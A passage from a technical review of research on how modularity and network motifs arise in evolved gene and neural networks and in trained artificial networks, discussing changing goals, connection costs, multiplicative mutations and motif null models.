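Kashtan and Alon got no modules when they switched between unrelated goals. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Modularity in a Model of Evolving Individuals*, Sun and Deem (2007) got modules from random changes in the environment, but individuals in their model also exchanged pieces of their genomes.

Each individual in the model is a sequence of 120 positions, which stand for the amino acids of a protein. A structure specifies which pairs of positions interact. The fitness of a sequence depends on its energy, and lower is better:

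$$H=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{N_D}}\sum_{i\neq j}\sigma_{ij}(s_i,s_j)\,\Delta_{ij}$$

Here $s_i$ is the amino acid at position $i$, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is 1 if positions $i$ and $j$ interact and 0 otherwise. The number of interactions, $N_D$, is always 346, so evolution can only move them. The random numbers $\sigma_{ij}$ represent the environment. When the environment changes, the program redraws each one with a certain probability (40% in the main runs). The old and new environments share no subtasks that a module could perform.

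Each of 300 structures had a population of 1,000 sequences. The sequences mutated and swapped segments, which were chosen from twelve fixed blocks of ten positions. The environment changed every 20 rounds. After 10,000 changes, the 5% of structures whose sequences had done best on average were copied, with mutations, to form the next generation of structures.

Sun and Deem measured modularity as the number of interactions inside the twelve blocks, which is about 22 in a random structure. This number rose steadily only when the environment changed and sequences swapped segments, both together. It rose faster when changes were more severe, and also when they were more frequent, up to about one change every five rounds. When changes came more often than that, the sequences could not adapt in time.

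The swaps explain this result because they give a larger benefit to structures with more interactions inside the blocks. When a good combination of amino acids evolves within one block, it still works after moving to another sequence if most of its interactions lie inside that block, but the swap breaks interactions that cross the block's edges. The benefit matters most when the sequences constantly have to adapt.

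So the change itself doesn't have to be modular, but in this model the experimenters still supplied the modules by choosing which blocks could move. The score also rose when the segments that moved had random lengths and starting positions. This makes the result more general, but it is less clear that the structures had modules. Random segments favour interactions between positions that are close together in the sequence, and these often fall inside a block even if the structure has no boundaries. A plain ring has a high Q for a similar reason.

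*The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, a review from Deem's group, calls Kashtan and Alon's result "templated" modularity because the goals already contain the modules. The description is fair, but the blocks in Sun and Deem's model are a template too. Sun and Deem's model also rewards adaptability more directly, because it selects structures for their average performance over thousands of environments, whereas Kashtan and Alon's selects circuits in every generation for their performance on the current goal.

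If gene exchange mattered in nature as it does in this model, bacteria that take up more genes from other species should have more modular networks. Takemoto also tested this and found a correlation of 0.41 with the early database, but with the updated one the correlation was only 0.15 and not statistically significant. The estimates of gene exchange cover only recent transfers, so a long-term effect is still possible.

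Goals can also vary from place to place. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* simulated populations of logic circuits in four places, each with its own fixed goal. All four goals combined the same kinds of subtasks, XOR and EQ. A tenth of every population migrated each generation. Every 100 generations, the simulation eliminated the population in one place, and migrants from neighbouring places repopulated it.

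| Goals in the four places | Average Qm without extinctions | Average Qm with extinctions |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Different, with shared subtasks | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Without extinctions, each population adapted so well to its own goal that migrants could rarely compete. An extinction gave migrants an empty place with a goal that was new to them, and the circuits that adapted fastest took it over. Among the ancestors of surviving circuits, 87% of successful moves were into places where the population had just died out, compared with 22% expected by chance. The surviving lineages had therefore faced a series of different goals, even though the goal in each place never changed. The modular circuits outcompeted the others despite having one more gate on average, which lowered their fitness by 0.05.

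Circuits evolved without recombination (the mixing of two parents' genomes) became as modular as those evolved with it, so modularity doesn't require gene exchange when the goals share subtasks. The recurring subtasks determine the modules in these circuits, as the recurring segments do in Sun and Deem's model.

### From evolution to trained networks

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who mentored the AI Safety Camp team, concludes from the circuit experiments in *Evolution of Modularity* that "modularity in the system evolves to match modularity in the environment." If an animal's requirements vary independently, separate organs let it adapt to one change without disturbing the rest. If the argument also applied to trained networks, researchers could predict a network's modules from its tasks.

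In evolution, the changing-environment explanation depends on competition between lineages. Gradient descent usually trains a single network, so no rival replaces it if it adapts slowly. The goal doesn't normally change either. Every batch contains different training examples, but one set of weights can do well on all of them, so training never has to rewire the network.

The two-by-two model of Kashtan and colleagues is one reason to expect the effect without competition. In that model, a single matrix follows the steepest path, as in gradient descent, and alternating goals lead it to the modular solution. But that solution satisfies both goals, whereas no network can answer both "left and right" and "left or right" correctly with the same weights unless it receives the current goal as an input.

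The AI Safety Camp team proposed a test with gradient descent. A network receives pictures of two handwritten digits, M1 and M2, and has to output a×M1 + b×M2. The experimenter changes a and b from time to time without giving them to the network, so it has to adjust its weights. It always has to recognise the two digits, whatever a and b are. A modular network would have a separate part for each digit and would need to change only its final step. But gradient descent adjusts every weight that contributes to the error, so just after a switch it would also alter the parts that recognise the digits, although they were already correct.

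A reader of the proposal ran a small trial and reported it in a comment. Some networks learned to output M1 + M2 for all 100 passes through the training data. For others, a and b were random whole numbers between −8 and 8 (but never 0) that changed every ten passes, and both were set to 1 for the last ten. To measure modularity, the reader kept one digit fixed, replaced the other at random, and compared the network's activations before and after:

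$$D=\frac{|\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{w}|}{\sqrt{|\mathbf{v}||\mathbf{w}|}}$$

The vectors **v** and **w** list the activations for the two pictures. If the network has a separate part for each digit, replacing one digit should leave the other digit's part unchanged, so a lower score counts as more modular. The average score was 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with changing goals, a drop of about a fifth. Each average comes from only about four runs, and once or twice a network with changing goals failed to learn anything.

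A more serious problem than the number of runs is that the score cannot distinguish separate units from thoroughly mixed ones. Suppose one unit's activation equals the left digit and another's equals the right digit. If the digits change from 3 and 4 to 3 and 0, only the second unit changes. Now suppose instead that the first unit gives the sum of the two digits divided by √2, and the second gives their difference divided by √2. Both units now change, but D is exactly the same, about 1.03, because mixing the activations in this way is a rotation, which preserves all lengths and distances. Changing the goals probably affected these networks, but the trial doesn't show that it made them modular.

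In *Dynamical Batching*, Ratier-Werbin, Lozano and Ruiz-García (2026) ran a larger and more careful experiment. They trained networks to sort points that lie on three interleaved spiral arms, emphasising each arm in turn in the training batches, and compared the results with training on balanced batches. For a network with 50 hidden units, rotating the emphasis raised accuracy on new points from 59% to 95%, averaged over 20 runs.

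By the end of training with rotation, the smallest set of weights that accounted for 80% of the variation as the emphasis moved from arm to arm contained 19% of the weights. With balanced batches, the smallest set that accounted for 80% of the ordinary fluctuations over the same periods contained 32%. The set was also more stable under rotation, with an overlap of 0.59 between one cycle's set and the next, against 0.33 for balanced batches. In a network with 500 hidden units, which learned the training points under both methods, the sets contained 3% of the weights with rotation and 15% with balanced batches.

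Ratier-Werbin and colleagues call this localization a weaker notion than modularity, and they do not claim that the wiring divides into groups. One would expect a small, stable set of switching weights from a modular network that changes only its final step, but also from a tangled network that has become good at a particular switch, as the AI Safety Camp team worried. Telling the two apart would require new goals with the same subtasks, or ablations that test whether separate groups of units handle the separate arms.

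Gradient descent can produce reusable, task-specific parts if the network's design helps. Sandbrink (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, trained a network with gates that control how much different sets of weights contribute. The gates learned faster than the weights, could not be negative and had a limited range. When tasks came in blocks, the network formed internal representations of the tasks, switched between tasks faster with practice, and could combine the representations for new tasks. The gates can adapt to a new task before the weights have changed much, so switching tasks does less damage to parts that already work. But the network's design already separated the gates, which switch between tasks, from the weights, which store skills.

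## Networks evolved with a cost on connections

Kashtan and Alon's explanation depends on goals that keep changing but share subtasks. Penalizing connections could produce modules even if the goal never changes. Nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. Since Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899, neuroscientists have suggested that selection for less wiring could produce modules as a side effect.

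Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson tested how a cost on connections affects modularity in evolving networks in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013). The closest earlier work was a 1992 study of networks that learned but did not evolve. Minimizing connection length made those networks more modular, but a later study could not reproduce the result with other learning algorithms.

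### The retina task with an unchanging goal

Clune, Mouret and Lipson used Kashtan and Alon's eight-pixel retina task, always with the goal "left and right". Each network had three hidden layers with at most eight, four and two units, and its performance was the share of all 256 possible pictures that it judged correctly. In 50 runs, populations of 1,000 networks evolved for 25,000 generations under selection for performance alone. Another 50 runs also selected for low connection cost, defined as the summed squared length of all connections:

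$$C=\sum_{(i,j)}|\mathbf{p}_i-\mathbf{p}_j|^2$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the position of unit $i$, and the sum runs over all connected pairs. The pixels are in a row, spaced a distance of 1 apart, and the output also has a fixed position. The program places the hidden units to minimize this sum, so a network's cost depends only on which units it connects.

Squaring heavily penalizes long connections. Suppose a hidden unit connects to two neighbouring pixels. Ignoring its other connections and the height of the layers, its best position is halfway between them, at a cost of 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. If the two pixels are at opposite ends of the row, seven units apart, the cost is 2 × 3.5² = 24.5.

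The program scored performance and connection cost separately, and performance mattered much more in choosing parents. When two networks competed to become a parent, the program chose the better performer three quarters of the time, regardless of cost. In the remaining quarter, a network won outright only if it was at least as good as its rival on both performance and cost, and better on at least one. If neither won, the program chose the one whose combination of scores was rarer in the population.

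| Median or share of runs | Performance alone | Performance and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right pixels in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| One unit with perfect answers for each half | 0% | 39% |
| Pictures judged correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues treat the separation of left and right pixels as a measure of functional modularity, but it only describes the wiring. The 39% figure is better evidence about function, because a network has solved the two subtasks separately if one unit's output is always right about the left half and another's is always right about the right half. By either measure, a large share of the runs with a cost did not divide the task this way.

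It is surprising that an extra demand on the networks improved their performance. Clune and colleagues suggest that cheap networks have fewer connections for evolution to get right, and that mutations in a modular network do less damage. Perfect networks were still hard to find. Collecting 50 of them took 110 runs with the cost and 320 without it. (At that rate slightly fewer than half of the runs with a cost succeed, so the median of 100% in the table was probably rounded up or a little lucky.)

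To test adaptation, the researchers made 1,000 copies of each perfect network, switched the goal from "left and right" to "left or right" or the reverse, and counted the generations until a perfect network reappeared. Networks evolved with a connection cost adapted roughly twenty times as fast as those evolved without one. This gives a possible answer to an old objection, that selection for adaptability cannot create the first modules because a network needs some modularity before it adapts faster. A connection cost could produce the first modules, and selection for adaptability could then add to them.

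### Why performance alone does not lead to modules

There are about 10⁹⁰ possible networks of this kind, too many to check. Clune and colleagues instead ran a search that rewarded networks for performing well and for differing in cost or modularity from those already found. They then mapped the best performance found for each combination of cost and modularity (Q).

Perfect networks appeared throughout the map, including many with high costs and low modularity. Selection for performance alone therefore does not push a population towards modular designs. Below a cost of about 125, however, perfect networks with lower costs were more modular, and those with the lowest costs were highly modular. Many of the runs with a connection cost ended in this region, but none of the runs without one did.

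The task partly explains this pattern. A network can solve it perfectly by combining the two halves of the picture only at the end, so it needs no earlier connections between them. Such connections also tend to be long, so removing them reduces the connection cost the most.

Clune and colleagues found the same relationship between low cost and high Q in random networks that performed no task, so the task can't be the whole explanation.

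### Other costs, layouts and tasks

Two checks suggest that the layout of the retina did not produce the result. The layout was a possible cause because the pixels of each object lie side by side, so a penalty on length discourages connections between the halves. When the cost was the number of connections, regardless of length, performance and Q were still significantly higher than without a cost. When Clune and colleagues kept the length cost but shuffled the positions of the pixels at the start of each run, the median Q was 0.35, not significantly different from the main result.

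Giving networks a random number in place of a connection cost did not have the same effect, so adding a second objective was not enough alone. The results were similar when the cost counted in every comparison instead of a quarter of them.

The effect was clearer on logic problems. One had five separate XORs, each with its own output, and another had nested XORs. Nearly every run with a connection cost produced separate modules for the parts of the problem, compared with almost none of the runs without it. Another group found that a connection cost also produced modularity in evolved designs for computer chips. *Evolving neural networks that are both modular and regular* (2014) combined the cost with HyperNEAT, an algorithm suited to evolving regular, repetitive wiring, and produced networks that were both modular and regular.

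Clune and colleagues also combined the connection cost with changing goals. Goals that switched between "and" and "or" at the most effective rate produced about as much modularity as the cost with a fixed goal, and the two together produced more. When the goals changed slowly, the cost was more effective. These runs reproduced Kashtan and Alon's effect on the retina task, which the AI Safety Camp team later failed to do. The effect is therefore not limited to the original program, although it may depend on the details of the algorithm.

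### High modularity on a task without separate parts

These results are harder to interpret because the cost also raised Q on a task that Clune and colleagues considered non-modular, which was to report whether any four of the eight pixels were black. The answer depends on all the pixels and has no separate left and right parts. The increase was significant, but smaller than on the ordinary retina task.

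(The task is not completely indivisible. A network could count the black pixels on each side and add the counts. But each side would then have to pass on a number from 0 to 4 instead of a single yes or no, so the boundary between the modules would be much less clean.)

Penalizing connections can make a network's structure more modular without a matching division of the task, so the modules in its wiring may not perform distinct subtasks.

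This problem is worse because Clune and colleagues report raw Q, which sparsity alone can raise. Espinosa-Soto (2018) measured this effect in random networks of ten nodes in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*. Networks with 20 connections had an average Q of 0.278, and those with 50 had an average of 0.135. Normalizing the scores removed the difference. The sparser networks' raw Q was about twice as high, close to the ratio of 0.42 to 0.18 in the retina experiment. The networks are too different for a direct comparison, but sparsity alone probably caused some of the increase in the retina experiment.

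Sparsity is a less plausible explanation for the separation of left and right. If each of the eight pixels were assigned to one of two modules at random, the left and right pixels would separate completely in only 2 of 256 cases. The layout makes this division more likely, but it cannot by itself make a unit's output correct for one half of the picture. The connection cost did help networks divide the retina task into its parts, but Q is a poor measure of how often it did so.

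Espinosa-Soto also simulated the evolution of networks of ten genes, each of which had to settle into a target pattern of active and inactive genes. Halfway through, Espinosa-Soto changed the mutations so that the expected number of connections fell from 40 to 20. With one target pattern, the networks were slightly less modular than chance both before and after the change (Z-scores of −0.44 and −0.63). With two target patterns, which agreed on five genes and differed on the other five, the Z-score rose from 2.17 to 2.89.

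In the second case, connections between the two sets of genes interfere, because one set has to change between the patterns while the other stays the same. Modules evolved under this pressure even when networks had about 70 of the 100 possible connections, though the modules were less pronounced. Espinosa-Soto concludes that sparseness is neither sufficient nor necessary for modularity but strengthens other pressures that favour it. Twelve real gene networks involved in development were all more modular than their randomized versions, by 0.4 to 11 standard deviations, so sparseness alone is unlikely to explain their modules.

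This isn't quite a test of connection costs. Mutation made these networks sparse regardless of which connections were useful, whereas a cost lets selection keep the useful connections and discard the rest. The difference seems to matter, because when Clune and colleagues dropped the cost and made mutations that remove connections ten times as common as those that add them, the networks became neither sparser nor modular.

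A test on physical robots was less informative. Livingston, Bernatskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Modularity and sparsity*, evolved controllers for ten small swimming robots, selecting for how much light the robots gathered. They expected sparsity and modularity to increase with performance. Average performance doubled over ten generations, but sparsity and modularity did not follow the same trend. Selection favoured controllers with few connections to the motors, and it affected modularity only because modularity was correlated with sparsity. But the experiment had no explicit connection cost, ten generations is a very short run, and a programming error made the controllers' outputs oscillate wildly.

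### Subtasks without separate modules

A connection cost can also help a network divide a task into parts without making the network more modular. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, evolved networks for logic problems with several levels. A network could solve the main problem by combining pairs of inputs with AND, pairs of those results with XOR, and the final two results with AND. Networks evolved with a connection cost were more hierarchical than those evolved without one. They also solved more of the intermediate steps. A step counted as solved if the output of one unit, or the summed output of several units in a layer, gave the correct answer for that step.

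Mengistu and colleagues then selected for low connection cost and good performance but against modularity. The resulting networks were no more modular, as measured by Q, than those evolved for performance alone. Even so, they were more hierarchical, solved more of the intermediate steps and adapted faster to a new problem. A search for modules in the wiring could easily have missed these steps.

They also acknowledge that sparsity might explain some or all of the faster adaptation, because a network with fewer connections has less to adjust. The same may be true of the retina networks that adapted in 3 generations instead of 65.

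### Mutations that multiply

Networks can also lose connections without an explicit cost, depending on how mutations change connection strengths. Most simulations with continuous strengths add a random number to a connection's strength. Biological mutations more often multiply it by some factor, because they alter the bonds between molecules. This adds or subtracts energy, and binding strength depends exponentially on that energy. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, compared the two rules under fixed goals.

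Their simplest model has two connection strengths, $x$ and $y$, and selection favours a sum of 1:

$$F=-(x+y-1)^2$$

Every point on the line $x+y=1$ is equally fit, so selection does not favour (0, 1) over (½, ½). Suppose $x$ is 0.01 and $y$ is 0.99. If a typical mutation adds or subtracts 0.1, one mutation takes $x$ to 0.11 or −0.09, and five increases take it to 0.51 (with $y$ adjusting to keep the sum near 1). If a typical mutation instead multiplies by 1.1 or 0.9, one mutation takes $x$ only to 0.011 or 0.009, and $x$ needs 42 increases to pass 0.5. Multiplicative mutations also cannot change a strength of exactly zero.

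With additive mutations, populations spread out along the line. With multiplicative mutations, they gather near (0, 1) and (1, 0), because they move very slowly once they are there. Multiplication can also shrink connections on average. If factors of 0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely, applying one of each turns a strength of 1 into 0.75. But this bias isn't essential, since Friedlander and colleagues obtained the same result with mutations that were as likely to double a strength as to halve it. Selection for the right sum prevents both strengths from shrinking to zero.

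Whether the remaining connections form modules depends on the goal. In a larger model, one matrix of connections leads from input signals to an intermediate layer, and another leads from there to the outputs. Selection favours pairs of matrices whose product **AB** equals a goal matrix **G**. Suppose that there are two inputs and two outputs, and that each output should simply copy its own input. The obvious solution uses one chain of connections for each output and no connections between the chains. But this one works just as well:

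$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Here every possible connection is present, and the unwanted effects cancel out. Almost all solutions are tangled like this one, and additive mutations lead to them. Multiplicative mutations instead lead to the solutions with the most zeros, in which both matrices are diagonal and the two chains are separate.

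Modules arise only when the goal matrix is diagonal or has blocks along the diagonal, with little or nothing outside them. If every input affects every output, multiplication still removes connections but doesn't produce modules. With three inputs and three outputs, such a goal allows at most 6 zeros among the 18 entries of the two matrices, and evolution reaches that number with various arrangements of zeros. A diagonal goal allows 12 zeros, which leaves three separate chains from input to output.

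The five separate XORs of Clune and colleagues meet this condition, but the retina task does not, because its single output depends on every pixel. The result for multiplicative mutations therefore doesn't directly predict the modules that a connection cost produced on the retina task.

The two studies also seem to disagree about whether mutation can make networks sparse without a cost on connections. Clune and colleagues found that frequently removing connections was not enough. One possible reason is that a single mutation in their simulation could restore a missing connection at a substantial strength. When mutations instead multiply connection strengths, a connection that has nearly disappeared needs many mutations to recover.

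Even when the goal has the right form, multiplicative mutations can fail to produce modular networks if selection is too strict. Populations get stuck in non-modular solutions because escaping them requires passing through networks that perform slightly worse. Friedlander and colleagues found that additive mutations could also produce sparse networks when connection strengths could not be negative, but real gene networks need negative connections for genes that inhibit each other. They could not think of a way to compare the two rules directly in living things, because biological mutations are already multiplicative.

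## Network motifs: useful designs or by-products of growth and pruning

Selection may favour network motifs for what they do, but motifs may also be by-products of how a network grew or how a researcher pruned it. The best-known examples come from biology. Milo and colleagues compared the gene network of *E. coli* and the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* with randomized networks:

| Network | Pattern | Real count | Randomized networks (mean ± standard deviation) | Z-score |
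|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* genes | Feed-forward loop | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| *E. coli* genes | Bifan | 203 | 47 ± 12 | 13 |
| *C. elegans* neurons | Feed-forward loop | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| *C. elegans* neurons | Bifan | 127 | 55 ± 13 | 5.3 |
| *C. elegans* neurons | Diamond | 227 | 35 ± 10 | 20 |

Chance accounts for about 7 of the 40 feed-forward loops in the bacterium and about 90 of the 125 in the worm. The randomized networks used to test four-node patterns kept every node's degree and the number of each three-node pattern, so a diamond could not score highly just because it contains a common smaller pattern.

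### What a feed-forward loop can do

Suppose gene A's protein switches on gene B, and gene C switches on only when the proteins from A and B are both present. *E. coli* controls its genes for digesting the sugar arabinose this way.

When a signal activates A's protein, gene B starts to produce protein. If time is measured in protein lifetimes, the amount of B's protein after time $t$ is $1-e^{-t}$ of its eventual maximum. If C needs half the maximum, it can't turn on until $t=\ln 2\approx 0.69$.

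If the signal lasts only 0.5 lifetimes, B's protein reaches 39% of its maximum and then declines, so C never switches on. If the signal lasts 2 lifetimes, C switches on after 0.69 lifetimes and switches off as soon as the signal ends, because A's protein is no longer active. The loop therefore does not respond to brief pulses, responds to longer signals after a delay, and shuts down immediately when the signal ends.

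In a plain chain, A → B → C, the brief pulse would also fail to turn on C. The direct connection from A to C adds the fast shutdown. Without it, C would stay on for another 0.55 lifetimes after the longer signal ended, until B's protein fell below half its maximum.

According to *Topological Generalizations of network motifs*, theory and experiments in *E. coli* have shown that feed-forward loops can work as "persistence detectors" of this kind. The worm's loops may do something similar. Milo and colleagues note that many of them start at sensory neurons, which may need to filter out brief fluctuations.

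But the wiring alone doesn't determine the function. If C needs only one of the two proteins, it switches on at once and stays on through brief gaps in the signal. If B's protein switches C off, C produces a short burst and then stops. The three circuits have the same arrows. More generally, one wiring pattern in a gene circuit can serve many functions (Payne and Wagner, 2015). Even if selection favoured a motif, a researcher could not infer its function from the wiring diagram.

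### Motifs without selection

Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, objected that a high Z-score is poor evidence of selection. They arranged 900 nodes in a 30 by 30 grid and connected them at random, with nearby nodes more likely to connect than distant ones. This procedure doesn't favour any small pattern, yet the worm's three motifs were all significantly more common in the resulting network than in 2,000 randomized versions of it.

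When nodes tend to connect to nearby nodes, and A connects to B and B connects to C, then A and C are probably close together, so a connection from A to C is also likely. The usual randomization ignores distance, which removes this effect. Neurons in the worm also tend to connect to their neighbours, so the worm's motifs could have the same origin.

Artzy-Randrup and colleagues also simulated networks that grow one node at a time, where each new node is more likely to connect to nodes that already have many connections. A small change in how these networks grew determined whether feed-forward loops were more or less common than in randomized networks. They were significantly more common when connections ran from older nodes to newer ones, and significantly rarer when the directions were random.

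Gene networks grow partly by duplication. If a gene is copied together with the stretch of DNA that controls it, the copy has the same regulators as the original. *Dynamic Changes in Subgraph Preference Profiles of Crucial Transcription Factors* points out that this creates a single-input module, a common pattern in which one regulator alone controls several genes. If the original gene has two regulators, duplication creates a bifan, in which both regulators control both copies. Copying gene C of a feed-forward loop produces a second loop. Solé and Valverde have argued that duplication and rewiring can account for motifs without any selection for their functions.

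Konagurthu and Lesk (2008), in *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks*, reported that common patterns are about as frequent in several large biological networks as in corresponding random ones. This conflicts with the counts of Milo and colleagues, not just with their interpretation. *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* raises the possibility that the modular structure of protein networks is also a by-product.

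Itzkovitz and Alon, two members of the group that introduced motifs, tested the spatial explanation in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*. They calculated how often each pattern should occur if connections depended only on distance. When three nodes have one connection between each pair, the arrows can be arranged in eight ways. Two of these are feedback loops (A → B → C → A) and the other six are feed-forward loops, so a purely spatial network should have three feed-forward loops for every feedback loop. The worm's full nervous system has 22 for every feedback loop. The network of connections with at least five synapses each, the same threshold Milo and colleagues had used, has no feedback loops.

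Signals in the worm flow mainly from sensory neurons in the head to motor neurons, so Itzkovitz and Alon also tried a spatial model in which nearly all connections point the same way. It matched several of the ratios in the full network but did not reproduce the many pairs of neurons that connect in both directions. It failed more clearly for the strong connections, where two four-node patterns should have occurred in a ratio of 0.8 to 1 but the actual ratio was 0.08 to 1.

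So distance and direction alone probably don't explain the worm's motifs. Other growth rules or selection could explain them, but Itzkovitz and Alon's calculation can't show which.

Selection may favour some patterns because they are stable. *Dynamic Properties of Network Motifs Contribute to Biological Network Organization* found that, among patterns with the same number of connections, the more common ones tend to settle down again after a small disturbance. But a pattern without feedback always settles down if each node's activity fades on its own, so any growth rule that makes feedback rare would produce much the same correlation.

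Selection may also have favoured some copies of a motif and not others. *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?* found that some feed-forward loops are much less likely than others under the usual null model. Only the loops whose intermediate gene, B, regulates few genes looked adaptive, and even these may have been selected for something other than processing signals. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues suggested checking whether very different organisms use the same motif to control the same protein, which is a better test than counting motifs. If they do, selection becomes a more plausible explanation.

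### Motifs in trained networks

Gradient descent involves no gene duplication, and most artificial networks have no spatial layout, but they have other features that can create motifs. In *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019) trained a network with 31 inputs, hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, and 4 outputs to sort artificial data into four classes. In one dataset, the 31 features formed a branching tree, like a series of questions about an animal (does it move, and if so, does it swim?). In the other, they formed four separate groups. Zambra and colleagues also compared three methods of choosing the initial weights.

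After training, every unit was still connected to every unit in the next layer, so Zambra and colleagues had to discard weak connections before counting motifs. They fitted a bell curve to the weights and removed those near its centre. Their cutoff would remove about 73% of the weights if the weights followed the curve exactly. They call the cutoff a free parameter and chose it partly to keep computing time manageable.

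Two four-node patterns stood out after training, whatever the dataset or the initial weights. Zambra and colleagues call them the diamond and the bi-parallel pattern. (These names usually refer to the same pattern, and the second pattern here is probably the bifan.) Both patterns are also common in cell signalling networks, so Zambra and colleagues suggest that trained networks and signalling networks may process information in similar ways.

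However, the same two patterns already stood out before training, when the weights were random, so learning can't have produced them there. The layers are a likelier cause. If one connection runs from layer 1 to layer 2 and another from layer 2 to layer 3, swapping their ends, as the usual randomization does, creates one connection that skips layer 2 and one that stays within it. The randomized networks then have fewer of the patterns that fit into layers, so the real network seems to have an excess of them. Zambra and colleagues acknowledge that the layered design may have biased their results.

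Zambra and colleagues also found that the networks with the most pronounced motifs at the start learned fastest, and they suggest that the motifs helped. But these networks also started with larger weights. Larger weights can speed up learning by themselves, and more of them pass the cutoff, which makes the initial motifs more pronounced. Six-node patterns did differ between the datasets, but they could not tell how much of the difference came from the data and how much from the initial weights or the randomness of training.

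Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2025), in *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*, studied many more networks, and larger ones. They trained 350 networks, each starting from different random weights, to control a simulated hawkmoth. Each network received the moth's initial state and its desired final position and posture, and had to output the moth's final velocities and the forces that would get it there. The networks had 10 inputs, 7 outputs, and hidden layers of 400, 400, 400 and 16 units. They repeatedly removed the weights closest to zero and retrained the networks until 98% of the 330,512 connections in each were gone, leaving about 6,600.

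Zahn and colleagues counted eight patterns in each network and compared the counts with those of 1,000 random networks. At 98% sparsity, chains (A → B → C, and the same with four units) were far less common than in the random networks. Converging patterns, in which two or three units connect to the same unit, were far more common, as were diverging patterns, bifans and diamonds. These differences were typically more than ten standard deviations. The results were similar across all 350 networks. The researchers suggest that motifs may encode a network's function.

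### Hubs can produce the same result

The random networks in this comparison had the same number of units and connections in each layer as the trained ones but did not keep each unit's degree, which the standard null model does. This difference matters a great deal for the patterns Zahn and colleagues counted.

A unit with $k$ incoming connections is the meeting point of $k(k-1)/2$ converging pairs, because any two of its connections form one. The total for the network is

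$$N_{\text{converging}}=\sum_i \frac{k_i(k_i-1)}{2}$$

where $k_i$ is the number of incoming connections of unit $i$. Because of the square, a few hubs (units with many connections) raise the total even if the number of connections stays the same.

Suppose that 500 connections run from a layer of 400 units to a layer of 100. If every unit in the second layer receives five, there are 100 × 10 = 1,000 pairs of connections that converge on the same unit. If 20 units receive 13 each and the other 80 receive three each, there are 20 × 78 + 80 × 3 = 1,800 pairs. Random placement gives about 1,240 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of about 35. The fairly modest inequality in the second case therefore produces a Z-score of about 16, although nothing else about the wiring is unusual.

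A null model that kept each unit's degree would remove the effect completely. Every randomized network would have exactly 1,800 converging pairs, the same as the real one. The number of diverging pairs wouldn't change either, because it depends only on how many outgoing connections each unit has. The number of three-unit chains would also stay the same, because the number passing through each unit is its incoming connections multiplied by its outgoing ones. Of the eight patterns, only the four-unit chain, the bifan and the diamond could still differ from the null model. These three would probably have less extreme scores, because bifans and diamonds contain converging and diverging pairs and become more common when there are hubs.

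Ecologists faced this problem in the 1970s, as Stone, Simberloff and Artzy-Randrup (2019) recount in *Network motifs and their origins*. The ecologists recorded which species live on which islands in a table of zeros and ones, and wanted to know whether some pairs of species avoid each other. Because some species spread more easily and some islands hold more species, a fair random table for comparison has to keep every row and column total. The connections between two layers of a pruned network form the same kind of table, so the same method would work.

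The high scores for converging and diverging pairs show that in all 350 networks, pruning left connections more unequally distributed among units than chance would. The shortage of three-unit chains shows that units with many incoming connections tended to have fewer outgoing ones than average. These patterns are real, but they concern how many connections each unit has, not a preference for particular small circuits.

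The results also do not show that the regularities depend on the task. All 350 networks had the same task, architecture and pruning method, and any of the three could explain why the networks resemble each other. Training the same architecture on a different task would help to separate these causes. Zahn and colleagues propose a comparison with randomly pruned networks, which would also help. They say that relating the patterns to function was beyond the scope of their work.

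There are also problems with the counting. Zahn and colleagues report 64,249 converging pairs and 64,182 converging triples in one of the networks. With about 6,600 connections, that many pairs would require units with around twenty incoming connections each. But a unit with twenty connections has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so the network should have at least 390,000 triples. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the program counted something else. (The description of the method also confuses a unit's inputs with its outputs, so the labels "converging" and "diverging" may be the wrong way round. The argument about hubs applies to both.)

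### Choosing the wiring first

Researchers can choose a network's wiring before training and see what it can learn, instead of counting patterns afterwards. Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, did this for every possible wiring of three or four units. Four labelled units can be wired in 4,096 ways, and there are 65,536 functions that turn four binary inputs into one binary output. Talpir and Schneidman trained each network on each function from ten different sets of initial weights and recorded the share of functions it learned perfectly.

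The networks ranged from learning almost nothing to learning nearly everything. More connections generally helped, and so did short cycles, in which a signal returns to its starting unit after two or three steps. The numbers of connections, two-unit cycles and three-unit cycles together predicted most of the differences between networks. In larger networks of up to 100 units, ten of which received inputs, adding three-unit cycles to sparse random wiring improved accuracy, and networks without cycles did poorly.

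This is better evidence than a Z-score that a pattern affects what a network can do, because Talpir and Schneidman changed the wiring themselves. But the set-up made cycles especially useful. The units cannot connect to themselves and keep no memory of their previous state, and the answer depends only on their state after three steps. An input can therefore affect the answer only by travelling along exactly three connections in a row. Without cycles, a four-unit network can contain only one path of that length, so its answer can depend on at most one of the four inputs. Two units that connect to each other can pass a signal back and forth until the third step.

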